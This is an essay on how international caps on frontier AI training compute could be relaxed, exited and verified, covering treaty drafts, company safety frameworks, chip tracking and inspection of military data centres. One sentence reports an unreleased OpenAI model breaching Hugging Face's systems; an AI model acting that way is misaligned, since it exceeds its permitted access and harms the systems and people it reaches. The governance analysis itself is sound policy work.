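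## AI proposals that keep a right to leave or resume

MIRI's draft would make a departing state give up its chips. Some other proposals to limit AI training would let a member leave with its data centres intact, and others have no rule on leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper for a machine learning workshop in Seoul in July 2026, examines how a cap on training compute should end. Earlier proposals covered this only briefly because the restrictions themselves were still being worked out.

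### Relaxing a cap and leaving the agreement

A cap can stop binding a state in two ways. The members can relax it together, raising the FLOP limit in steps as they become confident that larger training runs are safe. If they raise it so far that no developer will reach it, the agreement is over in practice. Alternatively, one state can leave while the danger that led to the cap remains. Finke wants an agreement that makes states more likely to relax the cap together and less likely to leave on their own.

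Past treaties offer little guidance on when to relax a cap on AI training. Finke reviewed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and found that none specifies achievements that would end it. This is understandable for biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. But most supporters of a cap hope to benefit from more powerful AI later, so they need a way to decide when the cap has served its purpose.

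The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China join, and that some countries outside the agreement can still build advanced AI, though less capably. It also assumes that no member can remotely switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke hopes for better conditions, but the assumed conditions are close to those of most arms treaties.

### Four tests

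Finke judges each possible condition for relaxing the cap by four tests, listed here in order of importance:

- Accuracy. The condition should hold only when the risks of advanced AI have fallen far enough, even if companies work hard to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to keep the cap in place.
- Sovereignty. A government should have a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks.
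- Verifiability. Everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
- Precedent. Similar conditions should have worked in earlier agreements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
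| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparing for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Conditions for lifting a cap that accurately track safety are often hard to verify. A fixed end date is easy to check but has no connection to safety. Counting AI incidents is nearly as easy, and one database listed 370 for 2025. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose, and a year with few incidents under the cap is weak evidence that AI would be safe without it.

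Even a precise safety test can mislead. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers to ten test questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the members had agreed to relax a cap based on the first result, they would have relaxed it too early.

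The supreme-interests clause lets a state withdraw over "extraordinary events". It scores low for accuracy almost automatically, because the test is whether AI has become safe enough to develop further, and a state that uses the clause is usually alarmed rather than reassured. A fairer test would be whether the clause releases states only when they face a real danger, but it would probably score badly on that too, since North Korea used such a clause to complain about inspectors. The low score for verifiability is easier to defend, because there is no way to settle whether a state's reasons were good enough, even though anyone can see that it has given notice. The clause scores high on sovereignty because the departing state judges those reasons itself.

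### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which the members would set up an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw at any time over extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

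Finke models the proposal on the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke would apply the limits on AI from the start and have members work out later how to relax them.

This is a sensible way to begin when nobody knows what would make advanced AI safe, but the ending is weak. If the agreement expires unless the members agree to extend it, a state that wants to resume only has to refuse consent in the fifth year, without any extraordinary event. Finke suggests that the consent of some members might be enough, which would stop a small state from ending the agreement, but a great power that lost the vote could still withdraw. Finke also warns that developers who expect a time limit to expire will prepare while it lasts. They could build data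 centres and collect training data without breaking the cap.

An unchanged cap would also weaken as algorithms improved. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's draft cites, a training run at the cap at the end of the fifth year would achieve what had taken about 243 times as much compute at the start. Finke accepts that a cap slows AI development without stopping it, but weakening on that scale could matter more than anything the new organization proposed.

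### How Finke arrives at four months

Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement, which has been well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. The shortest planned construction time for a very large, one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but the shortest time in which anyone has completed a leading AI data centre is about 4 months. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

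The calculation works only if the members notice the construction on the day it begins. If they take two months to notice, the cap will still bind them for two months after the outsider's data centre is ready. The notice period would therefore have to be four months at most, and a shorter one would be safer.

Finke points out that construction could become faster, especially if the cap is low enough for a smaller data centre to reach. This is a serious problem for a cap like MIRI's, which 1,000 H100 chips could reach in 29 days. An outsider could put that many chips in an existing building, so no useful notice period would be short enough.

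A short notice period also helps a member that simply wants to break out. It would keep its chips and data centres, and the others would have only four months to respond. The agreement could require longer notice unless the withdrawing member cites an outsider's construction of a data centre, which satellites have some chance of confirming.

In this scenario, relaxing the cap would be better than withdrawing. An outsider that catches up threatens all the members, so they could keep their inspectors in place and raise the cap together, as the naval powers raised their limit on battleships to 45,000 tons in 1938. Finke's distinction between relaxing and leaving suggests an escalator clause that would allow this, but the recommendation does not include one.

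### The appeal to the Washington Naval Treaty

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building advanced AI. In support, Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the disputed withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

The Washington treaty is a poor example of an agreement without an exit. Finke explains in an appendix that any party could end it on two years' notice, without giving a reason, once it had run for about 14 years. Japan gave that notice in 1934. This right was in one respect broader than a supreme-interests clause, which requires a party to claim that something extraordinary has happened. The treaty does offer some support for barring withdrawal for a long period and then requiring long notice. But 14 years is a very long time in AI, and Finke's agreement would last only five.

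The United States might have left the ABM Treaty even without a withdrawal clause. American government lawyers had already prepared an argument for suspending parts of the treaty that didn't rely on the clause.

Members would also need to be able to leave for reasons unrelated to outsiders. Without the clause, a state that suspected another member of training a banned model would have to show a material breach to free itself from the cap. Finke suggests that an outsider's sudden progress might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. However, that article requires the change to have been unforeseen, which would be hard to argue if the negotiators had discussed the danger and decided that it did not justify a clause. On balance, the clause should stay in even if every capable state joins.

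### Two earlier treaty proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a full draft treaty that would ban AI systems, both civilian and military, trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. States would have to regulate systems above 10²¹ FLOP. The ban covers possession and use as well as training, so members would have to give up existing models above the cap. A state that secretly kept a copy of one could run it again very quickly after leaving.

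The members would meet at least once a year to review the cap, and Miotti expects them to lower it as algorithms improve. They would also negotiate to create an international agency, which could lift the cap if it acquired "compelling evidence" that advanced AI could be built and used safely. Because the agency would also do research on powerful AI systems, it would be judging its own work, and its researchers might be too ready to believe they had succeeded. Until the members created the agency, nobody could lift the cap on these grounds.

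Article XIII of Miotti's draft lets a state withdraw to protect its supreme interests if it gives six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind its decision. Unlike MIRI's later draft, it does not require a departing state to surrender its chips.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with no cap at the outset. Developers whose models exceeded a compute threshold would have to submit to audits, and AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI, would examine the models during development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that work on it paused. The proposal, called a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, sets a condition for starting a pause but none for ending it, and includes no rules on leaving the treaty.

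The proposal is an outline, so these gaps may only mean that it is unfinished. But the condition for ending a pause can't be just the reverse of the one for starting it. Tests can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability, but the British institute has stated that they cannot yet certify that a system is safe. A pause would therefore be easier to start than to end, and a government should know that before it joins. Scholefield and colleagues also review a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that does name an end point. It would ban the riskiest development until "adequate safety and control mechanisms become available", though somebody would still have to decide what was adequate.

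Members of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty might also distrust each other's findings. Security rules may allow an institute to examine only models developed in its own country, so the United States and China would probably each judge their own models. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. The proposal includes no agreed response if those bodies approve a model that the United States considers dangerous.

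| Proposal | What starts the limit | What relaxes or ends it | Notice for leaving | Right to resume because another party has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | The agreement takes effect | Agreed safety conditions, or expiry after five years | Four months | No |
| Miotti | The treaty takes effect | An agency finds that advanced AI can be built safely | Six months | No |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Institutes find an unacceptable risk | Not specified | Not specified | No |

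MIRI's draft gives no such right either. Under Finke's and Miotti's terms, a state could cite a rival's banned training run as an extraordinary event, but it would have to respect the cap until its notice period ended. A rival with 100,000 H100 chips, running at the speed assumed in the previous section, could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations during Miotti's six-month notice period, or 600 times the cap. A state that took the danger seriously would be tempted to ignore the notice period or start preparing in secret before it had proof.

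### Company rules that depend on competitors

AI companies have already written rules of this kind for themselves. OpenAI's rule comes closest to a right to resume. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company announced that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

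OpenAI set four conditions for using the clause. It would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders advises on the safeguards its models need.

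Like the escalator clause of 1936, this clause would let OpenAI relax some limits while keeping the rest of its policy. Its trigger is easier to observe in one way, because a public release can't be secret, but a rival's safeguards are much harder to inspect than its product. The trigger requires a release, so a dangerous model that a rival used only internally would not count. None of the four conditions requires OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

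The rule that a company's safeguards must stay above its rival's should prevent a race to the bottom, but only if companies judge each other's safeguards correctly. Suppose two companies follow this rule and start with equally strong safeguards, but each underestimates the other's by 10 per cent. They take turns cutting their own to just above what they believe the other has. After ten cuts in total, the safeguards will have only about 35 per cent of their original strength, although both companies believe they have followed the rule. The condition on overall risk might stop this, but each cut would look small at the time.

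OpenAI may soon change the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The clause was apparently still in force on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the company's Astra model as a critical cybersecurity risk and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

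Anthropic once promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describe. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, instead commits the company to delay, in two situations, models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or that were set to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, though this commitment lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant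 lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

When Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, neither promise applies. Under its own clause, OpenAI would have to keep the original safeguards in place in the same situation, because it must confirm the change before relaxing them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to the company.

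Anthropic must disclose its reasons in more detail. If it believes the risk from AI across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because other companies' systems pose that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how that comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument about other companies plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve. The published reports may leave out sensitive details, and they appear only every three to six months, although some new models require an earlier analysis.

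Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause is somewhat persuasive. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. But Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it acted on a forecast, as the United States did when it left the ABM Treaty. Competitors could also rely on the old promise without guessing how Anthropic would judge them, which they can't do with the new ones.

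Both companies can also change the rules themselves. Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. It revised the policy four times between late February and July 2026, though some changes strengthened outside review.

Google DeepMind is less explicit about competitors. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that an internal body must approve a safety case before the company widely releases a model. It also reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges its security measures will bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. The company could use that as a reason to relax its security if competitors did not follow, but the acknowledgement does not identify an event that would justify doing so. The current version of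 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April.

### Whether governments have proposed a cap

Several governments have written compute thresholds into rules, but crossing them triggers oversight and does not forbid training. Scholefield and colleagues describe the main examples as of early 2025. The European Union places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A Californian bill would initially have covered models above the same threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The European threshold is ten times the compute that Miotti's draft allows.

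The proposals for an actual cap cited by Finke and by Scholefield and colleagues come from researchers and campaigners. One of the strictest, a treaty blueprint by Tolga Bilge, would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it entirely above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither paper names a government that has proposed a cap, and Finke wrote in mid-2026 that efforts towards an international agreement were still at a very early stage. Probably no government had proposed a cap by then, though one could have done so between then and December 2026.

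Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower AI development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

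## Detecting resumed AI training, including in military data centres

If governments agreed to cap AI training, a member could respond to a rival's violation only after detecting it. A training run leaves no crater or fallout, as a nuclear test can, so outsiders have to infer what chips are computing from visible evidence such as the chips themselves, buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.

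Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks. Monitors must keep new chips from reaching places outside their control, find existing chips hidden in such places, and prevent the chips under their control from being used to break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight earlier proposals and find that these focus most on chips already under control. They argue that enforcement would fail first in the search for hidden chips.

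### Following the chips

New chips are the easiest to monitor because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record each chip and follow it to a declared data centre. China's emerging chip industry would need inspectors too. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would require an updated register of AI chips every 90 days and 14 days' notice before anyone moved them.

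*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on the detection of secret data centres. This is partly because developers are learning to spread a training run across several sites, so a few modest data centres may replace a large one.

Production records are less help with chips that companies sold before the agreement. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even 1 per cent of that million would be enough for a cluster of 10,000 chips. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of them.

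### Finding a hidden data centre

A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Its cooling equipment stands out in satellite images because most buildings that need such equipment are much larger. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a classifier recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single analysis and intelligence agencies may do better.

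| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Outward signs | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large site and power supply | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooling plant | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost none; fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 790 years |

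These times assume the same chip speed as the discussion of MIRI's notice period. Satellites are more useful when the cap is high. The caps in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A violator would need about 80,000 chips to break the highest cap within a year, and that many are hard to hide. It would need only about 80 to break the lowest cap, MIRI's, and satellites are unlikely to find those. A low cap is safer if everyone obeys it, but members would be much less likely to know whether everyone did.

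Electricity records could help inspectors find data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and cold stores also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 20,000 such sites, inspectors would have 200 false alarms to check. Power companies would also have to hand over their records, and a cheating government could stop them.

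Detection is harder when a state is trying to hide its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not then rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest inspecting suspect sites and asking suppliers for their documents, since a data centre needs many specialized parts besides chips. They also suggest checking the designs of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear sites.

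Small clusters are easier to detect through people than through buildings. A whistleblower may know about a training run even if its organizers have spread out the chips. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, so a secret project would have to recruit from a group that intelligence agencies can watch. Even so, the Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its first senior defector came forward more than 14 years after the ban on such weapons took effect. An AI project could employ far fewer. A lone witness may also be mistaken or lying, and governments can seldom publish what they learn from spies and intercepted messages. Such evidence can help inspectors decide where to look, but it will rarely persuade other governments that a trigger has been met.

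### Telling training from ordinary use

Once monitors have found a data centre, they still have to determine what it is used for, because the same chips can train a model, which changes its parameters, or run a finished one, which is called inference. MIRI's draft forbids large training runs but lets members keep running existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference.

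With current methods, chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips running inference on text. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join in a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cabling but not the code. This is probably the most promising method, because it limits what the chips can do, so monitors have less to guess. It would fail if researchers found ways to train over slow connections, which is one reason MIRI's draft also restricts research on distributed training.

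Operators could also keep records of how they used each chip, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trusted. The records would have to be extremely complete to reveal a small training run. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than 0.1 per cent of a year's computing, so records that covered 99 per cent of the chips' activity could miss it. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 80 per cent of the year's computing and would be very hard to leave out of the records.

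In future, hardware might do some of the monitoring. Servers in known places can roughly locate a chip by timing its replies, because the delay limits how far away it can be, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake those replies. Scher and Thiergart also describe a sealed device that would sit beside a chip, save snapshots of its memory and compare them with the declared work. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Inspectors will have to be on site until such devices can withstand tampering by a determined government.

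Inference is also becoming riskier. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that by November 2026, AI had made "meaningful design contributions" to the company's most recent models. A state might therefore make progress by running permitted models on permitted chips, and inspectors looking only for training would find nothing wrong.

### Why armed forces resist inspection

An AI data centre is as large and immobile as a missile silo, but it can serve companies, spies and soldiers at the same time. According to Daley, inspectors checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security work. Even automatic reports could reveal secrets, since a pattern of outages shows how reliable a country's computers are. The other side could store the reports and analyse them later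 with better tools.

MIRI's draft would give armed forces another reason to worry, because chips gathered in known sites are easier for other states to disable or bomb. But Article VII makes some allowance for their objections by letting the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the inspections, use more automation, less access for foreign inspectors and stricter security at sensitive sites. The commentary acknowledges that armed forces and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring" of their data centres, and that separate rules could damage the agreement if other members thought them unfair. It says someone must still verify these sites, but leaves the members of the Executive Council to work out how.

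This concession is riskier than it looks because automatic devices would replace inspectors at some of the sites where a government would be most tempted to cheat, and according to the same commentary, current devices probably have flaws that would let owners bypass them. The United States and China could each veto the Technical Body's decisions, so either could reject a demanding verification method for its own bases. The Council must also approve challenge inspections (visits to suspect sites), so either country could apparently block one on its own territory.

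Limited access may still be useful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper on institutions for governing AI, suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitors. If an owner had tampered with 5 per cent of the racks in a large data centre, inspectors who examined 60 racks at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with, without reading any military data. But they would learn nothing about racks in a building they could not enter. Armed forces could reduce that problem by keeping AI chips out of their most secret bases and putting large clusters at separate, declared sites, but they might not want to depend on sites whose location an enemy knew.

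### One uninspected site

If a treaty exempted military sites altogether, a government could avoid the cap by moving chips to a base or hiring a company to train a model there. A training run there on 10,000 H100s would exceed MIRI's cap in three days.

Even an honest government would have trouble reassuring its rivals if one of its military sites were exempt from inspection. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is training above the cap at 10 per cent, and thinks 70 per cent of that risk lies in one exempt military site. Inspectors visit all the other sites, where they have a 90 per cent chance of finding any violation and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the government's estimate falls only to 7.5 per cent. Flawless inspections at those sites would have lowered it only to 7.2 per cent. If the government resumes training whenever its estimate is above 5 per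 cent, the threshold used earlier, it would still resume.

If inspectors could also enter the military site, and had just a 50 per cent chance of finding a violation there, a clean result would lower the estimated chance of cheating to about 4 per cent, and the government would stay in the agreement. Fairly weak inspections of the military site would therefore achieve more than perfect inspections everywhere else.

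A treaty might instead ban military training but reserve a right to resume it if a rival did. Each side would then want chips, data and staff ready, and its rival could hardly tell these preparations from a secret training run. Governments similarly kept stocks of poison gas under the Geneva Protocol so that they could retaliate, but a gas attack was obvious to the troops it hit. Neither side could see the other's military training, so both might end up training in secret, each convinced that the other had started. A government could also copy a finished military model to civilian data centres, so the effects of the exception would not be limited to the military. The right would be less dangerous if a party that used it had to announce the resumption and keep the site's monitors running.

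### Warning instead of a cap

Daley considers a weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would notify each other of large training runs without limiting them. Each would declare any run above a set amount of compute before it began, and an undeclared run would be a breach. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation.

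Mistakes would do much less harm under this arrangement. Because the parties would never have given up training, a false alarm could not lead them to restart a banned activity, and no government could use its rival's supposed cheating as a pretext for resuming. A government that failed to detect a secret run would still have its own AI programme. An honest party would also have less reason to hide a permitted run.

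But a country that expected its lead to bring lasting dominance would have no reason to share its plans, as Daley acknowledges. Only the country that was behind would welcome the bargain. A government that learned of a rival's enormous training run might also respond by starting a larger one. Undeclared runs on military bases would be as hard to find as they are under a cap, and the warning would come too late if monitors found one only after the state had trained and copied the model. Even early notice of superintelligence would be of little use to anyone who shares MIRI's fear of it.

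An agreement to give warning is still a more realistic first step than a cap, and keeping the records it required would be good practice for a cap. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that governments later used to monitor the nuclear test ban. People developing ways to monitor AI training would have to work much faster.

### When a rival can obey the cap and still pull ahead

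A trigger based on training compute would fail if a rival gained a dangerous capability while staying below the cap. Better training methods make this easier every year and shrink the data centres that monitors have to find. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, training that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 1,100 after two years and 120 after four.

Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary improvement. The other parties might have very little warning if another such invention came along.

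The latest evidence on the pace of progress comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published its models' loss on a sample of the company's own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, which it learns to do during pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

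In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from 13 of these models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.70 or slightly less. Getting there from 0.76 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

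Loss falls when a developer uses compute more efficiently, but also when it uses more compute, which a cap would prevent. The published figures do not separate the two causes, so they do not show that a fixed cap now weakens seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts it. The same post quotes a METR employee who thinks that more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If that is right, a cap would slow progress much less than its drafters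 hope. OpenAI also thinks that AI could conceivably bring a rapid succession of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, perhaps before governments have finished negotiating a treaty.

OpenAI proposes limiting loss as well as, or instead of, compute. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Such a limit would automatically account for better pretraining methods. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in reply. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cautioned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that other measures would have to make up for them.

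Loss misses improvements made after pretraining, a weakness that OpenAI itself lists. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although new reasoning methods had made the later model far more capable. Loss would also be a poor trigger for a treaty because monitors could measure it only with access to the model and a test that no developer had trained on. They could therefore apply the limit only to models they knew about.

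### A trigger that monitors could check

Governments would find it easier to agree on a trigger that did not require proof of what a computer had run. Monitors can establish fairly quickly that an owner has turned inspectors away, disconnected a monitoring device, lost track of chips or built an undeclared cluster above a certain size. The agreement should list these events as triggers, at military sites as well as civilian ones. A state that refused a visit to protect its secrets might be innocent, as Japan could have been in 1938, but it would have known in advance what limited access would satisfy the others.

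The parties should also agree on how large an undeclared cluster the monitors must be able to find, how reliably and how soon. Otherwise, Daley warns, opponents can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement, much as opponents of a nuclear test ban did with explosions in underground cavities. On current public evidence, 10,000 H100s is a reasonable starting point. The monitors could not verify compliance with a cap that a much smaller cluster could break within a year.

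Equipment also fails for innocent reasons, so the owner would need time to repair it. Since 100,000 chips can exceed MIRI's cap in seven hours, the chips should stay switched off until the monitors are working again. The first response to a listed event should be more inspections, followed by penalties such as loss of market access, which Daley also suggests. A right to resume training should apply only if the state still refused to cooperate.

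The cap would need frequent revision. MIRI's draft lets the head of the Technical Body change the thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, after which the Executive Council has to approve the change. But lowering the cap would not remove models a rival has already trained. The agreement would need a separate trigger, based on model tests, for dangerous capabilities that a state gained without breaking the cap, and inspectors could test only the models they were shown.
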